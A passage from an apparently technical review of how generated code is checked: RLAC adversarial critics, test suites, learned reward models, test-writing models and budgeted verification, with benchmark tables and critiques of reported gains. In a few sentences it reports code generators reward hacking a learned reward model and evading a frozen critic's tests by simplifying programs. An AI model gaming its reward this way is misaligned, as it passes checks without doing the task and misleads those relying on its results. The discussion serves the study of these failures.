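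The generators were the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an openly available code model with about 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained the Instruct version to follow instructions.

### From a proposed input to a verdict

The training loop is the same as for biographies, but the critic now proposes an input and the validator runs code:

1. The generator writes eight programs for each problem.
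2. The critic reads the problem and one program, reasons about possible bugs, and writes an input on which the program should fail. It makes two proposals per program.
3. The validator runs the input on a reference solution. If this produces no well-defined output, the test is invalid and the critic earns nothing.
4. Otherwise, the validator runs the generated program on the same input. If the outputs match, the program passes. If they differ or the program crashes, it fails and the critic earns its reward.

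The critic is instructed to leave out the expected output because the reference solution supplies it. The critic therefore has to guess where a program goes wrong but doesn't have to work out the correct output.

In the canvas example, the bug is in the line that handles resizing:

```python
new_canvas = [[0] * new_width for _ in range(new_height)]
```

This code builds a grid of the right size but copies nothing from the old canvas. The program therefore passes the untrained critic's test, which uses an empty canvas, but fails the trained critic's test, which uses a filled one.

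The untrained critic's reasoning was a list of stock edge cases, such as empty canvases and negative dimensions. The trained critic's reasoning identified a real bug, that the code never copies the existing data. The trained critic had evidently learned to read the program, but the example doesn't show that it can find bugs a test suite would miss, because almost any test that enlarges a canvas with a filled pixel would expose this one.

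The validator compares the program's output with the reference solution's, not with the task's requirements. If the reference also erased the drawing, the outputs would match and the faulty program would pass. A valid program can also fail. The task doesn't specify how to handle operations other than resize, fill or clear, and the generated code raises an error for them. If the reference returned the canvas unchanged, a test with an unknown operation would count as a failure, although neither program breaks the task's rules. A critic could learn to earn rewards from such inputs, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many of its successes are of this kind.

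### A test suite written by language models

Zeng and colleagues built their dataset, AceCode-87K, without human annotators:

1. They collected about 124,000 Python problems from three public datasets.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem in a standard format and made up about 20 tests for it.
3. A stronger code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote a solution to each problem, and they deleted every test that this solution failed.
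4. They dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests.

This left 87,149 problems and 1.38 million tests, or about 16 per problem. The third step removes many wrong tests, but it also removes a correct test whenever the 32B model's solution has a bug on that input. The suite is therefore probably weakest on edge cases that language models get wrong, where a critic could add the most.

For reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues kept the hardest quarter of the problems, about 22,000. The generator wrote eight programs for each problem, and each program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They used Reinforce++, an online algorithm similar to GRPO, and each run took up to six hours on eight high-end GPUs.

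RLAC still needs this test suite to check its reference solutions. AceCode-87K contains none, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept the ones that passed the dataset's tests. They report a 99.7% pass rate for the solutions they kept. RLAC therefore fully checks the reference solution instead of every program.

If the suite misses an edge case and the reference gets it wrong, the critic gets no reward for finding a program with the same bug. This risk is greatest with the Instruct generator, because the same model wrote the references. The filter may also have made the training problems easier, since a problem that the 7B model never solved would have no reference.

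### A reward model that learned from tests

Zeng and colleagues trained their reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, on pairs of programs for the same problem. They sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and ran the tests on each. If $s_i$ is the share of tests that program $i$ passes, they marked $i$ as better than $j$ when

$$s_i > 0.8, \qquad s_i > s_j + 0.4, \qquad s_j > 0.$$

The wide margin excludes pairs whose pass rates differ too little to be meaningful. The last condition excludes programs that failed every test, often because of a small syntax error or a missing package. About 300,000 pairs from 46,618 problems met the conditions, and the reward model was trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

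This learned score is roughly the alternative that was missing from the biography experiments, where nobody trained a reward model on FActScore verdicts. It needs no tests during reinforcement learning, but preparing it takes about 22 million test runs, 16 on each of about 1.4 million sampled programs. It therefore saves test runs only if developers reuse it for a lot of training.

### Results by benchmark

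Wu and colleagues trained RLAC on 2,000 problems drawn at random from the 22,000 and measured pass@1 on five benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and their Plus versions add more tests. BigCodeBench tasks use many library functions and are posed either as code to complete or as plain instructions. LiveCodeBench collects competition problems.

These are the scores for the Instruct generator:

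| Benchmark | Untrained | Reward model | Test suite | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.5 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval Plus | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| MBPP Plus | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BigCodeBench, completion | 49.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| BigCodeBench, completion, hard | 19.6 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| BigCodeBench, instructions | 41.8 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
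| BigCodeBench, instructions, hard | 20.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.2 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Average | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

And these are the scores for the base generator:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Reward model | Test suite | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.7 |
| HumanEval Plus | 79.3 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| MBPP | 80.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
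| MBPP Plus | 69.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| BigCodeBench, completion | 45.8 | 41.9 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench, completion, hard | 16.2 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| BigCodeBench, instructions | 40.2 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 42.1 |
| BigCodeBench, instructions, hard | 14.2 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.7 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Average | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |

RLAC had the highest average score with both generators and the highest score outright on six of the nine tests with each. With the Instruct generator, it came third on MBPP, behind training with the reward model and with the full test suite. It also trailed the full suite on BigCodeBench's instruction tasks, and all three trained models scored slightly below the untrained one on the hard instruction tasks. With the base generator, RLAC trailed the full suite on both sets of instruction tasks and only tied with the untrained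 model on LiveCodeBench.

RLAC's leads are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so RLAC's 93.3% is 153 problems and the full test suite's 90.9% is 149. Even if RLAC's generator solved those four extra problems and lost none, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. On completion tasks in BigCodeBench's hard subset, which has 148 problems, RLAC leads by two problems with the Instruct generator. Wu and colleagues report repeated runs for biographies but not for code, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.7-point gap in the Instruct average is due to chance.

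In three of four comparisons with the full test suite, RLAC's lead was larger on the Plus version of the benchmark. On MBPP with the base generator, for instance, it grew from 0.1 points to 2.3. The exception was HumanEval with the Instruct generator, where it shrank from 2.4 points to 1.2. The overall pattern does fit the idea that a critic teaches a generator to handle edge cases, since that improvement should show up more clearly on the stricter Plus tests.

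### Two versions of the untrained model

All 36 benchmark scores for the two rivals match those that Zeng and colleagues published, so Wu and colleagues evidently took them from the earlier paper. But only five of the untrained base model's nine scores match. Its HumanEval score rose from 61.6% in the earlier paper to 83.5% in the later one, and its scores on HumanEval Plus, MBPP and MBPP Plus also rose.

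A gap of 22 points for the same model suggests that the two groups prompted it or read its answers differently on those four tests. If the later setup produces higher scores, it may also have given RLAC an advantage over the other methods, which were evaluated with the earlier setup. On the five tests where the two papers' scores for the untrained model agree, RLAC averages 31.8 and the full test suite 31.3, which reduces RLAC's lead with the base generator from 0.9 points to 0.4.

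Whether the reward model helped the base generator also depends on which starting score is used. With the reward model, the generator averaged 49.1, which is 1.7 points below the untrained model's average in the later paper but 4.7 points above its average of 44.4 in the earlier one.

Wu and colleagues attribute the Instruct generator's lower HumanEval score after training with the reward model to reward hacking. This is weak evidence, because the score fell by only four problems and the same model's MBPP score rose by 3.2 points. The base generator provides stronger evidence. Training it with the reward model lowered its scores by 3.0 to 3.9 points on LiveCodeBench and both full sets of BigCodeBench tasks, where the papers agree on the starting scores. Training it with the full test suite raised both BigCodeBench scores and left the LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged. Zeng and colleagues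 also suspect reward hacking when they discuss training from the base model.

The reward model did better on a third generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that Wu and colleagues didn't use. Zeng and colleagues report an average of 51.5 with the reward model, 50.9 with the test suite and 49.6 without training. A score learned from test results can therefore match a full suite for some generators, at least over a short run, but do clearly worse for others.

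### Where the saving in tests comes from

Wu and colleagues count 192,000 tests for RLAC and 7.86 million for the full test suite, which they report as a 97.5% reduction. Most of this 41-fold difference comes from the number of training problems, which was 2,000 for RLAC and about 22,000 for the full suite, an 11-fold difference. RLAC also used 3.7 times fewer tests per problem, 96 compared with 357.

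Even 3.7 may be too high. Zeng and colleagues made one pass over the problems, with eight programs for each. At 16 tests per program, this takes about 2.8 million test runs. Wu and colleagues give 7.86 million and don't explain how they arrived at it. Reaching that figure in one pass would take about 45 tests per problem, more than twice the number Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write.

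| | RLAC | Suite, as reported | Suite, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Tests per problem | 96 | 357 | 127 |
| Total tests | 192,000 | 7.86 million | 2.8 million |
| Total compared with RLAC | 1 | 41 times | 15 times |

On the one-pass estimate, the suite used only about 1.3 times as many tests per problem as RLAC. RLAC runs two tests per program, compared with the suite's 16, but it returns to the same problems in each round, and its 96 tests per problem correspond to six rounds. Each RLAC test also requires running both the reference solution and the generated program, whereas a suite stores the expected outputs. RLAC may therefore have used more runs per problem than the suite.

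The critic probably uses more computation than it saves. It has to write 192,000 proposals, each with some reasoning, to avoid test runs that take very little computation. RLAC's generator did write fewer programs, about 96,000 compared with 176,000 in one pass of the suite method.

The experiment can't establish that RLAC needs fewer problems than training with the full test suite. RLAC reportedly matched the results of suite training with 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, but nobody trained with the suite on the same 2,000. If most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred problems, suite training might have worked just as well with a small sample. The training algorithms also differ, since RLAC uses repeated rounds of DPO. A clean comparison would use the same problems and DPO for both methods, and would include a run that checks each program with two tests drawn at random from the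 suite.

### Freezing the critic and changing the references

When Wu and colleagues repeated the Instruct run with a frozen critic, its hit rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. They report that the frozen critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones, and that the generator avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing bugs.

A critic's hit rate can also fall because the generator has fixed the bugs that the critic can find. The trained critic's steadier rate shows that the frozen critic was missing some errors, but not how much of the frozen critic's decline came from evasion and how much from real repairs.

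Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the reference solutions, to rule out the possibility that RLAC worked only because the generator and the reference came from the same family of models. The average was 56.5, compared with 56.6 for the original run. This check is also the closest the code experiment comes to a repeated run, and it makes it less likely that RLAC's average was a fluke.

The GPT-4o run also puts the frozen-critic result in perspective:

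| Training of the Instruct generator | HumanEval problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 146 |
| Test suite | 149 |
| None | 150 |
| RLAC with a frozen critic | 151 |
| RLAC with GPT-4o references | 151 |
| RLAC | 153 |

Training the critic raised the HumanEval score from 92.1% to 93.3%, a gain of two problems. Replacing the reference solutions lowered the score by two problems, so the gain from training the critic is no larger than the difference between two versions of full RLAC. Wu and colleagues report only a HumanEval result for the frozen critic, so the other benchmarks can't show whether training it helps. The critic's hit rate is better evidence for training it.

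### Test writers that have to predict the answer

Several other groups train a test-writing model against a code-writing model. Most of these test-writing models have a harder task than RLAC's critic, because they must produce the expected output as well as the input.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this is. Its test-writing model reads a problem and a faulty program. The model is rewarded for exposing the bug and for predicting the right output, which is checked against a trusted solution. To keep the task difficult, the system samples new programs from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the model's latest test but fails the human-written suite. GPT-4o-mini isn't trained, so only the test-writing model improves.

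On 911 faulty programs, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote a correct test that exposed the bug 37.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo and 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier test writer that learned by imitation. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs, which reached 34.0% without the adversarial search. Adding the search raised the number of programs whose bugs were exposed by about 27.

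A smaller comparison of rewards, also without the adversarial search, gave a result more relevant to RLAC. Li, Dai and colleagues counted how often the input alone would expose the bug if someone else supplied the correct output.

| Reward for the test writer | Output correct | Input exposes the bug | Whole test is correct and exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output and useful input | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
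| Only a correct test that exposes the bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Both parts, plus format | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

With the first reward, the test writer found a useful input for 63% of the programs, but it got so many outputs wrong that only 30% of its tests were both correct and useful. Inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases whose outputs are hard to work out. A reference solution supplies the correct output, so RLAC's design should roughly double the share of correct, useful tests wherever a trustworthy reference exists.

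Li, Dai and colleagues also used their test writer to provide rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter code generator. The resulting generator was much better than those trained with UTGen or an untrained test writer. The researchers didn't compare their test writer with a human-written test suite or a reward model in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the test writers can replace a full check.

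### Comparisons with a full suite

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did make that comparison. In their method, UTRL, both the test writer and the code generator learn. The test writer sees only the problem, not a particular program, and writes a whole set of tests. The system discards any test that a reference solution fails. If $V$ is the set of tests that remain and $\mathcal{P}$ a set of programs from the code generator, the main reward is the share of programs that fail at least one valid test:

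$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[1-\prod_{T\in V}\text{pass}(P,T)\Big].$$

Here $\text{pass}(P,T)$ is 1 if program $P$ passes test $T$ and 0 if it fails. The formula printed in the paper counts programs that pass at least one valid test, but the paper's worked example fits the version above. In that example, the writer produces five tests, three of which are valid. Four of the six programs fail at least one valid test, so the reward is 0.667.

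A second reward measures the share of tests that are valid, $|V|/\max(n,\tau)$, where $V$ is the set of valid tests, $n$ is the number of tests written and $\tau$ is the minimum denominator. Without this minimum, a single trivial test would earn the full reward. The code generator's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.

Lee and colleagues report that their code generator performed comparably to the same model trained on the dataset's own tests. This is a more modest claim than RLAC's, since it is only that learned tests can match a suite, not beat it. Developers no longer need a suite for each problem, although they still need a correct solution. The tests don't depend on one program, so a single set can serve every program for a problem. UTRL therefore targets the generator's typical mistakes, whereas RLAC's critic targets the individual program it is checking.

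CURE, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, works the other way round: it needs a trusted suite but no reference solution. A single model writes both programs and tests. The suite sorts the programs into correct and incorrect ones, and each new test then earns a reward as follows:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
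- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

The rule comes from asking when a pile of imperfect tests can still tell a correct program from an incorrect one. Let $p$ be the chance that a generated test is correct, $u$ the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and $v$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The average number of extra passes per test for the correct program is then

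$$\mu = p(1-u) - (1-p)v.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, enough tests will almost always rank the correct program higher. If $\mu$ is negative, adding tests makes the ranking worse. With $p = 0.3$ and $u = 0.5$, for example, the tests are useful only if $v$ is below about 0.21. Wrong tests do little harm if incorrect programs rarely pass them.

CURE improved the code accuracy of 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by 5.3%. But code generation was trained using the trusted test suite, so this figure doesn't measure how well generated tests work as a training signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment, using the trained test writer as the only source of reward for another model. They describe the improvement as competitive with training on trusted tests.

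Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *ReVeal*. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise. The final program earns reward for its pass rate, each revision for improving on the previous program, and each set of tests for the share that a trusted solution passes. The turn that wrote the program doesn't receive the reward for the tests, because the model could otherwise learn to write trivial programs that are easy to test.

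On LiveCodeBench, the model trained to write tests scored 34.8% on its first attempt, before any revision. The same starting model trained with a reward only for the final result scored 32.8%. Writing tests in training therefore seems to improve the first program by about two points, though the difference could also come from training over three turns instead of one.

| Method | Does the test writer see the program? | Trusted source in training | Comparison with training on a full suite or final result |
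|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Yes | Model-written solution that passed a suite | 56.6 against 55.9, average of nine tests |
| ATGen | Yes | Correct solution and human-written suite | None |
| UTRL | No | Correct solution | Comparable |
| CURE | No | Trusted suite | Competitive, as a separate reward source |
| ReVeal | Yes, its own | Correct solution and suite | 34.8% against 32.8% on the first attempt |

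RLAC is the only one of the five whose main comparison includes training with a learned reward model. All five still depend on a trusted solution or suite, as the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes of UTRL and CURE. A learned model is not yet an obvious substitute for either. In *RM-RF* (2026), Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues trained one to predict, without running anything, whether a new test would run successfully, cover more code and catch more planted bugs. Its average F1 score was 0.69, so a test writer rewarded by such a model could exploit its many wrong predictions.

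## Checking at answer time, without further training

The training comparisons change several things at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of the choice of checks. Selecting among finished outputs is a cleaner test. The generator stays the same and every checker evaluates the same candidates, so any difference in results comes from the checking.

### A full suite, ten tests or a reward model

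Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured how often each kind of checker picks a correct program and how many programs it can process per second. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 128 programs for each problem in four Python benchmarks, the hardest of which was CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The researchers compared four ways to choose a program:

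- **Full suite:** run every test and pick the program that passes the most.
- **Majority vote:** standardise the formatting and pick the program that the generator wrote most often.
- **Reward model:** pick the program with the highest learned score. The two reward models, with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same problem.
- **A few tests first:** discard every program that fails the first test, or any of the first ten, and then choose among the survivors by vote or by reward model. The version with a reward model is called staged verification.

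Their measure of accuracy is the chance that the top-ranked program in a random draw of 64 candidates is correct. They compute it exactly from the ranking of all 128. The program at position $i$, counting from zero, comes first in a draw if the draw includes it and takes the other 63 programs from those ranked below it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{\binom{128}{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{64}\binom{127-i}{63}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{program } i \text{ is correct}].$$

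The top-ranked program has half the total weight and the next has a quarter, so the result depends almost entirely on the first few programs.

| Method | CodeContests accuracy | Programs per second | HumanEval accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.55% | 64,778 | 84.21% | 48,078 |
| Reward model (1.5B) | 6.34% | 22.53 | 81.37% | 64.14 |
| One test, then vote | 15.72% | 131.73 | 87.62% | 1,020.54 |
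| One test, then reward model | 16.86% | 58.35 | 85.98% | 63.32 |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.12% | 120.93 | 92.46% | 650.77 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.06% | 65.80 | 90.05% | 72.83 |
| Full suite | 20.69% | 2.95 | 95.97% | 22.19 |

The full test suite also defines which programs count as correct, so no other method can be more accurate. On CodeContests, only 20.69% of draws contain a correct program. The reward models were timed on a GPU and the tests on a many-core server, but the two cost about the same to rent.

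Most of the gain comes from the tests. On CodeContests, a single test raises the accuracy of majority voting from 2.55% to 15.72%, and nine more tests add 1.40 points. Replacing the vote with the reward model then adds only 0.94 points and nearly halves the speed. The reward model is faster after the tests than on its own, because ten tests first remove 90% to 97% of the programs.

On HumanEval, running ten tests and then taking a vote reaches 92.46% accuracy. Replacing the vote with the reward model lowers this to 90.05% and runs at about a ninth of the speed. The reward models were trained on CodeContests and school mathematics problems, so HumanEval was less like their training data. The vote was also harder to improve on there, since the generator's most common program was usually right. The reward model helped more when a 14-billion-parameter generator wrote the CodeContests programs,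 raising accuracy after ten tests from 25.83% to 28.10%.

Orlanski and colleagues report that staged verification increases throughput by 11.64 times and reduces accuracy by 8.26%. These figures match averages over the two reward models and three benchmarks, with the loss measured relative to the full suite's accuracy, not in percentage points. By the same calculation, ten tests and a vote reduce accuracy by 8.44% and run at about 31 times the full suite's speed, compared with about 13 times for staged verification. On average, the reward model recovered almost none of the lost accuracy and more than halved the speed.

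Checking 100,000 CodeContests programs cost $28 with the full suite, $1.30 to $2.40 with staged verification, and under 70 cents with a few tests and a vote. For one problem with 128 candidates, the full suite costs about 3.6 cents, and ten tests and a vote cost about a tenth of a cent. The saving therefore matters mostly to developers who check huge numbers of programs or whose test suites run much more slowly than these.

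### Does it matter which tests run?

The ten tests were the first ten in the suite. To check whether that choice mattered, Orlanski and colleagues tried five random subsets on programs from two smaller generators. With one test, the false-positive rate averaged 86.3% for one generator and 79.6% for the other. With ten tests, the averages were 60.1% and 51.2%. These rates typically varied by only three to five points between random subsets. (Rates this high are hard to reconcile with the removal of over 90% of programs, unless they give the share of surviving programs that are wrong.) The researchers conclude that incorrect programs from these models tend to fail many different tests, so any one test works about as well as another.

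This resembles the random-choice control that the RLAC experiments lacked. When most candidates are badly wrong, a critic adds little to the first round of checks, because almost any test exposes them. It could help with the candidates that pass, which are more like the canvas function in that they handle ordinary inputs but fail on particular ones. But the room for improvement is limited, since ten tests and a vote already come within 3.57 points of the ceiling on CodeContests.

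Running the full suite on the programs that pass the first ten tests would match the full suite's accuracy, because a program that fails any of those tests can't be correct. Orlanski and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it for future work. If 3% to 10% of the programs remain, and each takes as long to check as an average program, the system would process roughly 24 to 54 programs per second. The true speed is probably lower, since a program that keeps passing has to run every test, while a bad one may stop at its first error. Even so, this could be a better use of computing time than a reward model.

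### Bugs that a reward model overrates

To see what the reward model misses, Orlanski and colleagues looked at programs that it ranked among the best 16 of 128 but that failed the first test. Three patterns were far more common in these programs than in correct ones:

- loops that continue for as long as a list has items in it (46 times as common)
- arithmetic on very large integers (40 times)
- removing items from a list while looping over it (22 times).

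The last of these makes Python skip items, so code that looks like a sensible way to clean up a list leaves some of the unwanted items in place. The reward model doesn't seem to penalise this pattern. For CodeContests problems with at least one correct solution, it appears in 1.3% of all programs and in 2.1% of those ranked in the top 16.

Division errors are also easy to miss. In Python, `int(x/2)` and `x//2` both give 1 when `x` is 3, but when `x` is −3 the first gives −1 and the second gives −2. The two expressions look similar, so a model that reads the code without running it may give them similar scores. A single test with `x` set to −3 would reveal the difference.

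A second piece of evidence is less convincing. Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 97 out of 128, while programs that the tests removed averaged 65. Orlanski and colleagues infer that the reward model ranked the removed programs about 31 positions too high. But when tests remove at least 90% of the candidates, as ten tests do on CodeContests, the average rank of the removed programs has to be near the middle. Even if the reward model put all of them at the bottom, their average rank would be no worse than about 71.

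### When nobody has written the tests

These results depend on trusted tests with known answers. For a new problem, a language model may have to write the tests, including the expected outputs. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with reward models in *Scoring Verifiers*. For each problem in HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus, they collected five programs that ranged from almost entirely wrong to fully correct on the benchmark's own tests. They then ranked the five using either ten tests written by a language model or a reward model's scores. Ranking at random would put the best program first 20% of the time.

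| Checker | HumanEval: best first | HumanEval: worst last | MBPP: best first | MBPP: worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.2% | 73.8% | 60.1% | 68.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 40.5% |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

AceCodeRM-7B is the reward model that served as a baseline for RLAC, and AceCodeRM-32B is a larger version. Both were slightly worse than test writers of the same size at finding the best program on HumanEval, but clearly better on MBPP. Tests therefore lose the large advantage that trusted tests had on CodeContests when the test writer has to predict the outputs. Stronger test writers regain some of that advantage. Tests by o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, beat every reward model in the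 study on both benchmarks.

The reward models were much worse at identifying the worst program. This does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the top-ranked program. It could matter in training, where a weak generator often produces only wrong programs and has to learn from the differences between them. Ficek and colleagues partly defend the reward models, arguing that a program that fails most tests may still have merits, so the order of wrong programs is partly subjective.

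Writing more tests can make up for some wrong ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked the best HumanEval program first 83.8% of the time with ten tests and 91.6% with more. Its accuracy levelled off on MBPP, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's began to level off at about 20 tests.

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write up to 200 programs per HumanEval Plus problem and another write up to 100 tests, then picked the program that passed the most tests. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more of them increased the share of problems solved, by 11 percentage points for programs from Llama3-8B and 5 points for programs from Llama3-70B. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

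The CURE analysis in the previous section suggests why. On a hard problem, many of the generated tests may be wrong, and the correct program may then pass only slightly more of them than the other candidates do. Chance can easily hide such a small advantage. If the advantage halves, the system needs roughly four times as many tests to detect it.

However, accuracy fell as the number of candidate programs grew when Llama3-70B wrote the programs and Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests. Ma and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong program that happens to pass the tests.

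Ma and colleagues also trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes tests, and compared it with a reward model that grades each program. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Generator and benchmark | No checker | Reward model | Tests by CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, HumanEval Plus | 53.6% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3-8B, MBPP Plus | 49.2% | 48.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval Plus | 83.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
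| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP Plus | 71.6% | 69.0% | 75.2% |

The reward model lowered accuracy on MBPP Plus with both generators, but Ficek and colleagues found that reward models did well on that benchmark. The two studies used different reward models, test writers and candidates, so neither result shows how reward models and generated tests compare in general.

### More tests for harder problems

Since hard problems gain most from extra tests, spending the same number on every problem looks wasteful. Ma and colleagues trained a probe on the language model's activations to predict $\lambda$, the share of the generator's attempts at a problem that succeed. They then treat the value of spending $b$ units of computation on the problem as

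$$q(b) = 1 - (1-\lambda)^b,$$

which is the chance that at least one of $b$ attempts succeeds. Each additional unit goes to whichever problem gains most from it. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the first three units add 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they add 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. The easy problem gets the first unit, and most of the later ones go to the hard problem.

This improved results on MBPP Plus by at most about 0.5 points over fixed allocation with the same total compute. One reason for the small gain may be that the formula gives the value of extra attempts at a solution. An extra test only helps to choose among existing solutions, so its value may not follow the same curve.

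### Picking outputs by the generator's uncertainty

A system may also have one output for each of many requests and enough budget to check only some of them. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, studied how to pick those outputs from the generator's own probabilities. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yang takes three measurements from these probabilities:

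- how improbable the chosen tokens were on average
- how close the model's two leading options were at its least certain point
- how close they were across the whole output.

A weighted sum of the three gives an uncertainty score $s$. Some outputs cost more to check than others, so the system divides by an estimated cost $\hat{c}$, based on the length of the prompt, and checks the output if

$$\frac{s}{\hat{c}} > \tau.$$

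The method sets the threshold $\tau$ from the outputs it has already seen. If it can check 20% of outputs, it checks each one whose ratio would fall in the top fifth of those seen so far. The scores take almost no extra compute, since the generator computes the probabilities anyway. Unlike a critic's feedback, they don't show which test would expose the mistake.

Yang measured the hit rate, the share of checked outputs that turned out to be wrong. The code problems come from MBPP and the mathematics problems from a dataset called MATH. These are the results with a 20% budget:

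| Generator and task | Random choice | One threshold | Separate thresholds by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, code | 54.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, code | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 52.7% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.6% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, mathematics | 60.8% | 77.4% | 75.8% |

On code, one threshold beat random choice by only two to six points. A single threshold works well only if a given score means the same thing for every kind of problem, and here it did not. Yang divided the code problems into four groups by estimated cost and looked at how Qwen3-8B's outputs fared in each:

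| Estimated cost | Outputs that were wrong | Checked with one threshold | Checked with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 42.3% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Second quarter | 50.0% | 21.6% | 20.9% |
| Third quarter | 58.1% | 18.6% | 21.7% |
| Highest quarter | 71.4% | 15.1% | 19.1% |

With a single threshold for all groups, the cheapest group, which had the fewest errors, received twice as many checks as the most expensive group, which had the most. Dividing by cost favours cheap outputs, and in the most expensive group the uncertainty score's correlation with errors was also too weak to distinguish from zero. A separate threshold for each group compares outputs only with others of similar cost, so roughly a fifth of each group's outputs are checked.

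These group figures also show that the hit rate can rise without the system catching more errors. If each group contains 125 of the 500 problems, the system made about 107 checks with one threshold and about 101 with separate thresholds, and found about 64 errors each way. The hit rate rose because the system made fewer checks. Yang acknowledges that the measure can favour a system that leaves some of its budget unused.

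Separate thresholds did worse on mathematics, especially with small budgets. At a 10% budget, they cut Qwen3-8B's hit rate from 52.4% to 32.2%. Forcing checks into every group wastes them when the overall ranking is already good. Yang's remedy is to try both methods on a sample with known answers and use separate thresholds only if they help there and the groups really differ. At a 20% budget, this kept most of the gains on code and matched the single threshold on mathematics. The remedy needs labelled examples of the same kind of problem, which is a real drawback for a system meant to save on checking.

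### Picking steps of a coding agent

A coding agent can be checked at many more points, because it may take dozens of actions before it submits a solution. At each check in the preliminary study for *SWE-VERIFIER*, an agent running on the MiniMax-M2.7 model proposed five possible actions, and the same model chose one. There was no outside validator, so the checks were learned judgments rather than tests. The study used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

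| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The agent solved three more tasks when only its closing steps were checked than when every step was, at little more than half the cost. The three extra tasks could easily be luck, because each row with checks comes from one run, and repeated runs without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, or seven tasks. The difference in cost is much more reliable, although it leaves out the cost of the separate model that identified which phase the agent was in. Checking every step shortened the agent's work from 46 actions to 36, but this saved far less than the checks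 cost.

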